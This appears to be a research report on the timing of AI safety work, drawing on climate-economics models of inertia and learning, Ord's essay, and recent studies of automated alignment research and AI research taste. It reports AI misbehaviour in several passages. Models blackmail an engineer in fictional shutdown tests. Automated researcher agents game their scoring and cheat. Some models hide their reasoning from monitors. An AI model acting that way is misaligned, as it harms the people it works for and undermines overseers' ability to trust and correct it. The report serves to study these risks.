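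A simplified calculation shows why the harder job should start first. Suppose that adding x units in a year costs x², and ignore interest and wear. Over 30 years, a country must add 30 units of clean equipment in industry and 6 in buildings. The cheapest plan is to spread the work evenly, adding 1 unit a year in industry and 0.2 in buildings, even though the last unit added each year then costs five times as much in industry as in buildings. Leaving all the work until the last ten years would triple the cost in both sectors, from 30 to 90 in industry and from 1.2 to 3.6 in buildings. The delay therefore adds 60 to the cost in industry but only 2.4 in buildings.

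In a more realistic simulation, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues found that it could be better to spend $25 to avoid a tonne of CO2 in industry than $15 to avoid a tonne in buildings. Early spending in industry avoids some emissions now and leaves less to build later, when the country would otherwise have to hurry. They stressed in a VoxEU article that this holds even when nobody expects technology to improve.

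They also compared their model with the usual kind, in which a country can choose any level of cuts each year regardless of what it did before. Both models had the same costs and the same limit on total emissions. In the usual model, the plan for the first year was to spend $100 billion and cut 12 billion tonnes of CO2, about 40 per cent of the world's emissions. In the model where equipment takes time to build, it was to spend $300 billion and cut less than 1 billion tonnes. Anyone who judged the larger programme by its first-year results would think it had failed badly.

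### What learning can and cannot do

All these plans assume that planners will eventually find out how dangerous climate change is and respond sensibly. As in the land and factory examples, the prospect of learning is a reason to spend less now, but also a reason to emit less now.

In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), the economist Charles Kolstad compared the two effects and found that the build-up of carbon matters less than it seems to. Suppose the world plans to emit 100 units of carbon but may learn in ten years that the safe total is only 60. If it has emitted 30 by then, it can still emit up to 30 more and stay within the limit. It would need to take carbon back out of the air only if it had already emitted more than 60. But money spent on a clean power station is lost whenever the news is good. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility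 and Learning* (1997), also concluded that the prospect of learning could justify either higher or lower emissions today.

Inertia weakens Kolstad's reassurance because it can put the world in serious trouble long before emissions reach the limit. After the bad news, the world in the example has 30 units left and is emitting 30 a decade. At that rate it must stop emitting altogether after ten years, but its energy system takes 50 years to change.

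What people learn may also be wrong. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) used the term "negative learning" for cases in which new information moves scientists away from the truth. In one of their examples, better chemical models in the early 1980s led scientists to lower their estimates of how much ozone industrial gases would destroy. In 1985, British researchers reported a deep hole in the ozone over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. A planner who had postponed a decision to learn more would have become less worried just as the damage was appearing.

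A plan to cut emissions later may have the lowest total cost if every government follows it, but each new government has a reason not to. Tol points out that such a plan leaves most of the cost to later governments, which did not choose the target and can weaken it. The models that favour delay usually assume a single planner who keeps a promise for decades. In *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty* (1997), Tol concluded that policymakers who expect less ambitious successors should do more themselves.

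### A rising or a falling carbon price

Much of the later argument concerns the carbon price, which is what an emitter should pay for each tonne of CO2. William Nordhaus's DICE model, the standard tool since the early 1990s, generally produces a price that starts low and rises. The price starts low because, in the model, the damage from an extra tonne emitted early in the century is small and comes far in the future, when the world will be richer.

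Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019), in *Declining CO2 price paths*, approached the problem as investors would a risky asset. Their planner makes decisions in 2015, 2030, 2060, 2100, 2200 and 2300, learning more each time about how fragile the climate is. The planner can be very averse to risk without being equally reluctant to shift spending between today and the future. Standard climate models use a single number for both attitudes, like the α in Epstein's savings problem. When Daniel and colleagues used one number and raised it to match the caution seen in financial markets, the early carbon price fell almost to zero, because the planner became too reluctant to give up anything today for a richer future. When they used separate numbers, more caution about risk raised the price.

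The resulting carbon price starts high, may rise briefly, and then declines as uncertainty resolves and clean technology becomes cheaper. Early cuts work like insurance, which is most valuable when uncertainty is greatest. Bad news does more harm the later it comes because less time remains to respond.

They also calculated the cost of delay by forbidding cuts during the first period and working out how much extra consumption would compensate people. A five-year delay was as bad as losing 11 per cent of consumption in each of those years, a ten-year delay 23 per cent, and a fifteen-year delay 36 per cent. Because a longer delay raises the annual loss and makes it last longer, the total grows roughly with the square of the delay. A one-year delay costs about $1 trillion and a ten-year delay about $100 trillion. These figures are far more alarming than those of Ha-Duong and colleagues, partly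 because they include damage from climate change as well as the cost of cuts. They also depend heavily on the chance of catastrophe, and Daniel and colleagues admit that their assumptions about it are at best too conservative and at worst arbitrary.

Van Wijnbergen, van der Ploeg and Olijslagers (2020), in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices*, rejected the declining price. In their model, which also separates the two attitudes, damage grows with the economy and raises the price, while falling uncertainty only slows the rise. The price declined only when they let people remove enormous amounts of carbon from the air, and even then the decline began after 2200. They also doubted that learning would reduce uncertainty about the damage at all. They argued that governments should subsidise progress in clean energy directly if it needs encouragement.

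The disagreement matters less than it appears to for decisions made this decade. Van Wijnbergen and colleagues also want a significant carbon price at the start, and they want governments to commit to the whole price path so that companies will invest. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues found that a price that starts low and rises is compatible with heavy investment from the first year, so a rising price does not mean that most of the work should come later.

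Nordhaus's DICE model is still in use, though economists have changed it considerably. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *CO2 as a Risky Asset*, note that the model's usual recommendations allow much more warming than the 1.5 to 2°C limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement, but that other researchers brought it into line with 1.5°C by updating its damage estimates and discount rate. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, teaches doctoral students to start from DICE, then add learning about the climate and treat attitudes to risk and time separately. The old conclusion that cuts should start gently now seems to depend on particular assumptions.

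Some of the choices the 1996 paper left open have since become harder. In the Paris Agreement, governments adopted a goal near the strict end of the range economists had been debating, which is roughly the surprise Ha-Duong and colleagues had wanted to insure against. Wigley observed in 2019 that meeting the 1.5°C goal would probably mean exceeding it for a time, and might require removing carbon from the air.

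### What carries over to AI safety

The result about inertia applies beyond carbon. Delay does a lot of damage when the time left is short compared with the time a system needs to change. For AI, an early arrival date shortens the time left, as a low CO2 ceiling does for carbon cuts. Suppose a government needs ten years to build a competent inspectorate, and the deadline is either ten or forty years away. If it starts now, it may pay some salaries earlier than necessary. If it waits five years and the deadline was the earlier one, the inspectorate will be only half built when the deadline arrives. A safety test that takes three weeks to write has almost no inertia, so this argument is no reason to write it years ahead.

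Several reasons for cutting carbon later are weaker for AI, which favours acting earlier than the climate models would suggest. Discounting has little effect over a few years. At 5 per cent a year, a $100 bill due in 50 years is worth about $9 today, but one due in five years is worth $78. Developers also replace AI models much faster than utilities replace power stations, so an early safety rule would force them to scrap less equipment early. And while the ocean absorbs some carbon dioxide as people wait, no similar process reduces the danger from AI.

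Technical progress is harder to judge. People learn to supervise AI systems partly by trying, and this learning by doing favours an early start. But AI companies are also building better research tools for commercial reasons, and safety researchers will be able to use them whether or not they started early. This resembles the progress that Wigley and colleagues expected even without early carbon cuts, though it is probably much faster than 1 per cent a year. It favours postponing the work that those tools will do well.

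The insurance argument also applies to AI, as does its main weakness, that the answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Daniel and colleagues could draw on a century of climate science and still had to choose their catastrophe figures by judgement. Anyone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has less evidence. Tol's warning about weaker successors applies too, because a later government may depend on AI for its economy or its army and be less willing to restrain it.

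### Where the comparison fails

Scientists can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and estimate, to within 100 billion tonnes or so, how much more the world can emit before it reaches a given level. Wigley and colleagues could recommend delay because they could calculate when it had to end. There is no comparable measure of AI danger. The computing power used in training is measurable, but nobody knows how much of it is dangerous, and better methods keep changing what developers can do with a given amount. A government that plans to wait until the last safe moment therefore can't calculate when that is. It would also struggle to decide what a large programme should work on, which is a reason for spending early on measurement and on people who can change direction.

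The climate debate also rested on tested physics. Economists disagreed about costs and discount rates, but they worked with simple climate models that had been checked against past observations. The accepted range for the warming from doubled CO2, 1.5 to 4.5°C, was wide but bounded. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when a more capable system will behave badly, so they run a greater risk of spending early money on a mistaken idea. That is a reason to defer large commitments to any one approach. They are also more prone to negative learning. If several generations of AI models behave well, people may relax, even though the next generation could have abilities that make earlier good behaviour a poor guide.

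Climate change is also gradual. The IPCC expected temperatures to rise by 0.1 to 0.2°C a decade over the following fifty years. A government that cut too little could observe the warming and cut more later, at a higher cost. Even in the models with tipping points, the planner has later decisions to make. An AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct mistakes, in which case a government would have to finish its essential safeguards beforehand. If harm from AI built up slowly and visibly, as it does with climate change, the case for starting modestly and adjusting would be stronger.

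The last difference is that safety work can go out of date. A tonne of carbon left in the ground in 1997 is a permanent benefit, and an insulated building saves energy for decades. In the formula of Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, δ is the share of its value that an investment loses each year. If δ is 4 per cent, about two-thirds of the value is left after ten years, but if it is 50 per cent, only about a thousandth is left. A monitor built for one model may lose its value that fast, while an inspector's training probably will not.

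The case for starting with the expensive option therefore applies to safety work that is both slow to build and slow to go out of date. But the paper assumes a planner who knows the carbon budget and can always finish in time, and a government preparing for AI cannot be sure it will. It should give less weight to a project that would take twenty years, however durable the result, and more to one that could be useful within five. Even a well-chosen programme may look wasteful at first. After a year of training, the new inspectors might not have examined a single model, and a quick test of an existing system would seem a much better use of the money.

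## What later research gains from better knowledge, better models and AI labour

Some safety work addresses the wrong danger from the start. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay about preventing human extinction and comparable disasters, Ord described people as nearsighted about time, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would stop it.

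Ord gives the example of a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that she should have worked on policy, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord would blame her for depending so heavily on luck when she could have waited until she knew more, though not for failing to foresee these outcomes.

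Nearsightedness favours later work, but Ord named four effects that favour earlier work. Course setting means checking whether people are heading in the wrong direction and redirecting them, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means gaining a lasting ability, such as a degree or political influence, which can be used for longer if gained early. Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Serial depth favours an early start on research that must pass through many stages in order, though Ord was least certain of this effect and did not know how many years of head start it would justify.

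Growth in money and membership can have the largest effect. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, because new members recruit others. This growth slows once the people easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that expands too quickly may change its values or collapse.

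Ord guessed that research on a particular safety technique done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses use the same baseline, an hour of good organising would have been worth at least a hundred hours of research on a particular technique. Ord offered these figures as plausible and did not calculate them. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins the respect of other academics, or gives a young movement something concrete to raise money for, and he counted these benefits as course setting and growth too.

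### When fewer years remain

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was then 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among a subgroup of leading AI researchers, the median was 2050.

Simple arithmetic suggests how much the advice depends on that assumption. Suppose both effects build up at a steady rate and reach a factor of ten after 30 years. With n years left, specific research done now is worth 10^(−n/30) times as much as the same research done at the end, and growth work is worth 10^(n/30) times as much. With 30 years left, growth work is therefore worth 100 times as much as specific research. Ord's current median of 2038 leaves about 12 years, which reduces the factor to about 6. Kokotajlo's March median of 2030 leaves about 4 years, which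 reduces it to below 2, so a funder could easily prefer a good research project to an average recruitment drive.

The arithmetic probably overstates the value of specific research, because nearsightedness depends on how much the technology will change before the danger arrives. If AI changes as much in the next four years as Ord expected it to change in thirty, specific research could still lose nine-tenths of its value, and growth would have only four years to compound. It is therefore more certain that a short timeline weakens the case for growth work than that it strengthens the case for specific research.

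Early course setting keeps more of its value. A field that is about to receive a great deal of money or AI labour gains a lot from choosing the right problems first, even if it has only a few years left.

### Studying systems closer to the dangerous ones

Researchers who wait can study systems that are more like the ones they worry about. In 2014 nobody could test whether a language model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers at Anthropic have since run that test in fictional scenarios, and models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. They call this "agentic misalignment" because the model takes harmful actions by itself instead of only giving a bad answer.

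In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved this way and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary conversations. This had been enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but it was no longer enough once Claude could use software tools and act for itself.

They then tried several remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The obvious one was to train the model on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test. This reduced Sonnet 4's rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for declining to do wrong, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

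A very different dataset did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice, so Claude never has to act. Training on these conversations still improved Claude's behaviour in situations where it did have to act, and on a broader automated assessment. Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, also helped. Combined with stories about AIs behaving well, they cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent.

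Training against the particular failure generalised less well. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone there. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it removes the symptom researchers would use to detect the problem. A narrow early fix could therefore be worse than none if a government is waiting for the risk to become visible, because the fix could hide it.

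These results support Ord's preference for general early work, but they also support waiting. The researchers needed a misbehaving model to find out which training would help, and several results surprised them. They also measured how well training carries over between situations in models of similar ability. Carrying it over to a system that can outwit the people testing it is a bigger step.

A finding can also depend on parts of the training process that the researchers did not vary. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on documents that described different intended values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models adopted different values. A method that works well today might therefore produce different results after a developer changes an earlier stage of training.

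Researchers who study how AI models work internally have recently moved towards shorter projects. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly sought a complete account of how neural networks work. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

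One of Lindsey's reasons is that there is now more to investigate. Claude and other systems have misbehaved outside the laboratory, for instance by directing cyberattacks at real people and systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People may soon have to look inside a model to notice problems they can now find by reading its output.

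Some of the long research programme may have started too early. But Anthropic had a team that could turn to these problems because it had spent years employing people to examine neural networks before there were any incidents to investigate. A funder who had waited for the incidents would have had to hire a team first. Ord made the same argument for building general resources.

### How much safety research AI can already do

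The second reason to wait has become much stronger since 2014. Ord mentioned in passing that later researchers would have better tools, and those tools can now do some of the research.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude an open problem about how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. A small language model took the person's place and taught a larger one. A score of 0 meant the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

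The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could fit their methods to the test. They also cheated, for example by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose to work out which answer was correct. Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding datasets, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough.

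Anthropic then had Claude try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception, violations of privacy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's initial score and a perfect one. The improvements held up on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

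On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favoured Claude, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. But much of the usefulness of AI labour comes from being able to make that many attempts.

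In one part of the study, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is close to what people who favour deferral hope for, and perhaps each generation of AI could align the next, with people doing less of the work each time. However, Anthropic did not test whether such gains would survive extensive further training. The method also needs a benchmark for the bad behaviour, and some failures are too rare or too new to have one.

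### Whether AI can judge what to research

A laboratory also needs someone to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability separately from programming. Each AI model or human expert being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for everyone. The eight tasks were open-ended problems in AI research, including one kind that involved protecting a model against hostile prompts. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used in AI research.

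Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task and used the best result. They then measured how much computing time each model needed to match that result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

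The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of recent acceleration. The speed at which models reach a good answer is improving faster than their ability to surpass it. Even so, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Under Ord's timeline, postponing a five-year project by seven years is worthwhile if it makes the project more than 1.6 times as valuable. A thirtyfold fall in cost could easily add that much value to research that AI can do on its own.

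Much safety research is less suited to AI labour than the tasks in TasteVal, which all had a reliable score. Nobody has a reliable score for whether a model would betray its users in a situation that has never occurred. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance.

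TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that another human expert would agree 77 per cent of the time. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper correctly pointed out that the experts had been able to discuss their choices and change them, while the models had not. Before those discussions, the experts had agreed with each other no more often than chance would predict. Choosing safety research is hard for experts too, so it is difficult to say how far behind the models are.

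Studies in other fields have found a similar weakness. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models predicted the broad directions well but did far worse on specific approaches. Proposals were scored on their resemblance to human research, so an original idea would score poorly.

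### What AI labour needs from earlier work

Leaving research to later AI systems works only if people can trust the results. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to examine about 1,600 records of its automated researchers and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4 per cent). Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. The changes Lindsey describes make it doubtful that reading this reasoning will remain a reliable way to catch cheating for much longer. Someone has to develop another way to check the work before a laboratory hands over important research.

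Wen and colleagues tried to make their test hard to exploit, but the agents cheated in ways none of them had predicted, and found new ways when the researchers blocked the old ones. The researchers now think the main obstacle to alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. An AI that keeps working to raise the wrong score could give its developers a false sense of safety.

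Early work on checking AI research becomes more valuable as the expected amount of AI labour grows. Suppose a group of researchers can do 30 researcher-years of safety work before AI takes over most of the research, and AI will then do 100 before the deadline. If people can verify only 30 per cent of what the AI produces, they get 30 useful researcher-years from it. If the researchers spent their own 30 years on better ways of checking, they might raise the share to 60 per cent. That would add 30 useful years, as much as working directly on alignment would. If AI were going to do 1,000 researcher-years of work, an increase of 3 percentage points would be enough to match that.

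A supporter of deferral could rightly reply that AI will help with the checking too, as it did in Anthropic's study. But a laboratory that uses one AI to check another needs a reason to trust the checker, and that reason has to come from people or from a system they have already tested. The period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous could also be short, because AI that speeds up safety research will speed up the development of more dangerous AI as well.

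AI systems that do research also rely on ideas that people had earlier. In Anthropic's study, 98 per cent of Claude's proposals for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique, which Claude then refined. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI submitted and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. AI has shown more originality elsewhere, notably in solving open problems in mathematics. For now, automated alignment research seems to do best when someone has already published a promising idea for it to improve. That makes early foundational research more valuable, because AI may later be able to develop ideas that their authors lack the time to develop.

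The evidence suggests that well-defined technical problems are the best ones to postpone, which would have seemed odd in 2014, when they were the most attractive ones to work on early. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that automation could free researchers to work on vaguer and riskier questions. These are largely questions of course setting, such as which failures to worry about, how to recognise them and what evidence should persuade a developer to stop.

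### Learning by waiting, by use and by research

People who expect to know more later may have three processes in mind. Knowledge may arrive with time, as when companies build better research tools for commercial reasons. It may come from using AI, as when Anthropic learned from its models attacking real systems. Or it may come from dedicated research, such as the fictional dilemmas in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Only the first process continues if a safety funder does nothing and society does not use the technology.

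Acemoglu and Lensman, who advise society to adopt AI slowly, assume that people learn by waiting. In their numerical example, AI has a 20 per cent chance of proving disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries that have adopted AI cannot then give it up.

The best policy in this example is to adopt AI very slowly. If AI raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. If AI raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The wait is longer partly because a more capable technology can do more damage, and partly because the loss from delay is small compared with the enormous benefits still to come.

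Their formula for learning explains why it takes so long. If p is the initial probability of disaster and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if one were coming, the probability after t quiet years is

pe^(−λt) / (pe^(−λt) + 1 − p).

If p is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, five quiet years reduce the probability only from 20 to about 16 per cent, and 20 quiet years reduce it to about 8 per cent. Anyone who expects transformative AI within a decade therefore can't learn much from quiet years.

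In the model of Gans, where people learn by using AI, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of possible uses in which society has adopted it. Suppose again that there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is harmful. If society adopts AI in half of its possible uses and sees no harm, the probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7),

or about 18 per cent. Gans therefore favours faster adoption when society can easily reverse it. When it cannot, the advice depends on what people believe at the start. Optimists who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should hold back a little in order to learn first. Pessimists who would otherwise avoid it may want to adopt a little, as the price of finding out whether they are wrong.

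Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers look for harm without any adoption. A laboratory with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real harm provides the same reassurance as adopting AI in half of its uses, and exposes far fewer people to danger. If better research raised that chance to 90 per cent, finding no harm would reduce the probability of harm from 30 to about 4 per cent. Gans's model treats this chance of detection as fixed, but he thinks governments should try to raise it, which in practice means paying for safety research during the delay.

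Laboratory tests work best when a system behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had excellent results on one test, but they were weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Gans also doubts that laboratory tests can reveal harms that depend on how people respond to AI, such as students losing interest in their work. Some learning about these harms has to come from use, which is a reason to release systems gradually and watch them closely, provided that society could survive the harm and reverse it.

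Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone learns the same things at the same time. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo assume instead that a company learns more than its regulator as it develops a technology, and is more willing to take risks. Development can't be undone. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how it learns, and wants a rule that works reasonably well in the worst case.

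The recommended rule is an adaptive limit on how far the company may develop or deploy the technology. Below the limit, the company pays no extra tax and can do as it likes. It must stop at the limit, however confident it has become. The regulator raises the limit when its own evidence is reassuring and lowers it when that evidence is worrying.

Giving the company freedom below the limit is useful because the company accepts more risk than the regulator does. If it learns something bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. The limit protects against a problem that Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose a company will continue as long as it thinks the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, while the regulator would accept only 5 per cent. As months pass without an accident, the company gradually lowers its estimate from 19 per cent to 15 and then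 to 12. It continues throughout, although a regulator with the same information would have stopped it at every point. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a firm limit, such learning can be worse for society than if the company learned nothing.

The result depends on the gap between the company's interests and society's. If companies bore all the harm they caused and judged risk as the public does, there would be little reason to limit them. The result also depends on a regulator that can measure how far development has gone and enforce a limit on it, which is difficult for AI. In the version of the model where the regulator learns nothing, the limit never moves. So a government that wants to relax or tighten its rules as evidence comes in must fund some of that evidence itself or rely on what the companies choose to tell it.

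## Lead times for research, people and institutions

Before a government can get its own evidence about AI, it has to find the money, hire people who can test models, and either persuade companies to give them access or pass a law requiring it. Spending more shortens some of this delay, but the part that money cannot shorten determines how late the work can safely begin.

### Why some work cannot be hurried

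Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, objected to measuring software projects in "man-months" because the unit implies that ten people working for one month get as much done as one person working for ten. This holds for work like picking cotton, where workers don't need to communicate with each other, but adding people doesn't shorten a nine-month pregnancy. Much of the work of debugging a program also has to happen in order.

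Most jobs lie somewhere in between, because people can share the work but have to spend time training new workers and coordinating. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three people and 45 for ten.

In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 man-months of work, but the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. That leaves 9 man-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so the team completes only 2 man-months of work that month. Five people then have one month to do the remaining 7 man-months, and they have lost time dividing up the job again. The project is about as late as if the manager had hired nobody. Brooks's Law, which he admitted was a gross oversimplification, is that adding people to a late software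 project makes it later. Extra staff are much more useful if they arrive before the work becomes urgent.

Ord cited Brooks when he gave serial depth as a reason to start research early, but noted that the business examples covered a couple of years at most. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks alignment could need far longer. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagined that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. A funder could leave the first kind of work until five years before the deadline, but would have to start the second kind 25 years before it.

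Soares expects the work of observing existing models to be easy to divide, since many people can study many models at once, but expects theoretical work to be harder to divide. In the worst case, theoretical progress has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and can see past it, as Soares thinks happened in quantum physics.

Readers of the post objected that these examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, and that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, when governments employ enormous numbers of people. One reply was that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader pointed out that it may take a lot of easily shared research to discover which long problems are worth starting.

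The 25-year figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured the serial depth of alignment. If it were right, an early start would no longer help much, because Kokotajlo's March distribution left only about a 10 per cent chance that expert-level AI was more than 25 years away. Soares instead concludes that researchers should avoid work that brings powerful AI closer, even if it also helps with alignment. If powerful AI is 26 years away and such work brings it two years closer, the research that takes 25 years can't be finished in time, and completing all the other research does not make up for it.

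AI labour removes some of the limits Brooks described. A new copy of a model starts with everything the other copies know, and it can read their code and records without years of training. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But parallel work still has limits. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each experiment shorter. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins could have.

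These limits apply to AI capabilities research as well as safety research. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster allowed for unknown bottlenecks by assuming, with 25 per cent probability, that AI would need at least six months to go from automating programming to surpassing top experts. Such a bottleneck gives safety researchers more time, but it helps them only if their work has fewer steps that must happen in order. The situation is dangerous if powerful AI is only a few such steps away and aligning it will take many.

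### People and trust

Training people is slow for similar reasons. A government can pay for more doctoral students, but it cannot shorten a doctorate to six months, and the number of good supervisors limits how many students can be trained at once. Movements also take years to grow. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined.

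Hiring experienced people is faster than training new ones, except for governments. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, reports that American and European agencies are struggling to fill important AI posts. Private companies can pay many times as much, American hiring procedures are slow and outdated, and European institutions face political pressure to balance the nationalities of their staff. The paper suggests that the United States create a reserve corps of private-sector experts who could advise the government in an emergency. This would shorten the lead time in a crisis, but someone would have to recruit and vet the members beforehand.

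Institutions also need practice before they trust each other with confidential information. A company will hesitate to share details of an unreleased model with an agency that has no record of keeping such information confidential. British and American testers have examined models together before release, which gives both governments a channel they could use in an emergency. Agencies that had never exchanged confidential results would have to decide who could see what during the emergency itself.

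### A rule for when to start

The earlier formula compared starting now with starting after a fixed wait. A planner who reviews the decision regularly has a simpler choice between starting now and waiting one more period. Starting is the better choice when the expected loss from waiting another period is greater than the value of what the planner would save or learn by waiting.

As before, L is the lead time and F(t) is the probability that the deadline falls within t years. Let V be the loss if the work is late. Work that starts s years from now is late with probability F(s + L). Waiting a further d years is a mistake if

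V × [F(s + L + d) − F(s + L)] > B,

where B is the value of what the delay would save or teach.

Suppose a two-year task must be finished before expert-level AI arrives, and the arrival date follows Kokotajlo's March distribution. The task would finish late in 27 per cent of cases if it began in 2026, and in about half if it began in 2028. The delay adds 23 percentage points, so if finishing late would lose 100 units of value, waiting must bring savings or lessons worth at least 23 units. If the task uses resources worth 10 units, waiting could save at most those 10, so it would still have to improve the results by at least 13. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier since March, so both percentages are probably too low now.

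That half includes cases in which the deadline passes before anyone has started. A planner who reaches 2028 before expert-level AI arrives can exclude those cases, and the chance of being late is then 23/73, or about 32 per cent. That is the right figure for deciding what to do in 2028, but it would be a mistake to use it in 2026 to decide whether waiting is safe.

The rule also implies that delay may matter less for very long projects, because the amount it adds to the risk of finishing too late depends on how quickly that risk is rising around the completion date. On Kokotajlo's March figures, a four-year delay adds 35 percentage points to the risk for a project due in January 2029, but only 13 for one due in January 2033, which is already late in 63 per cent of cases. A ten-year project will probably miss the deadline even if it begins now.

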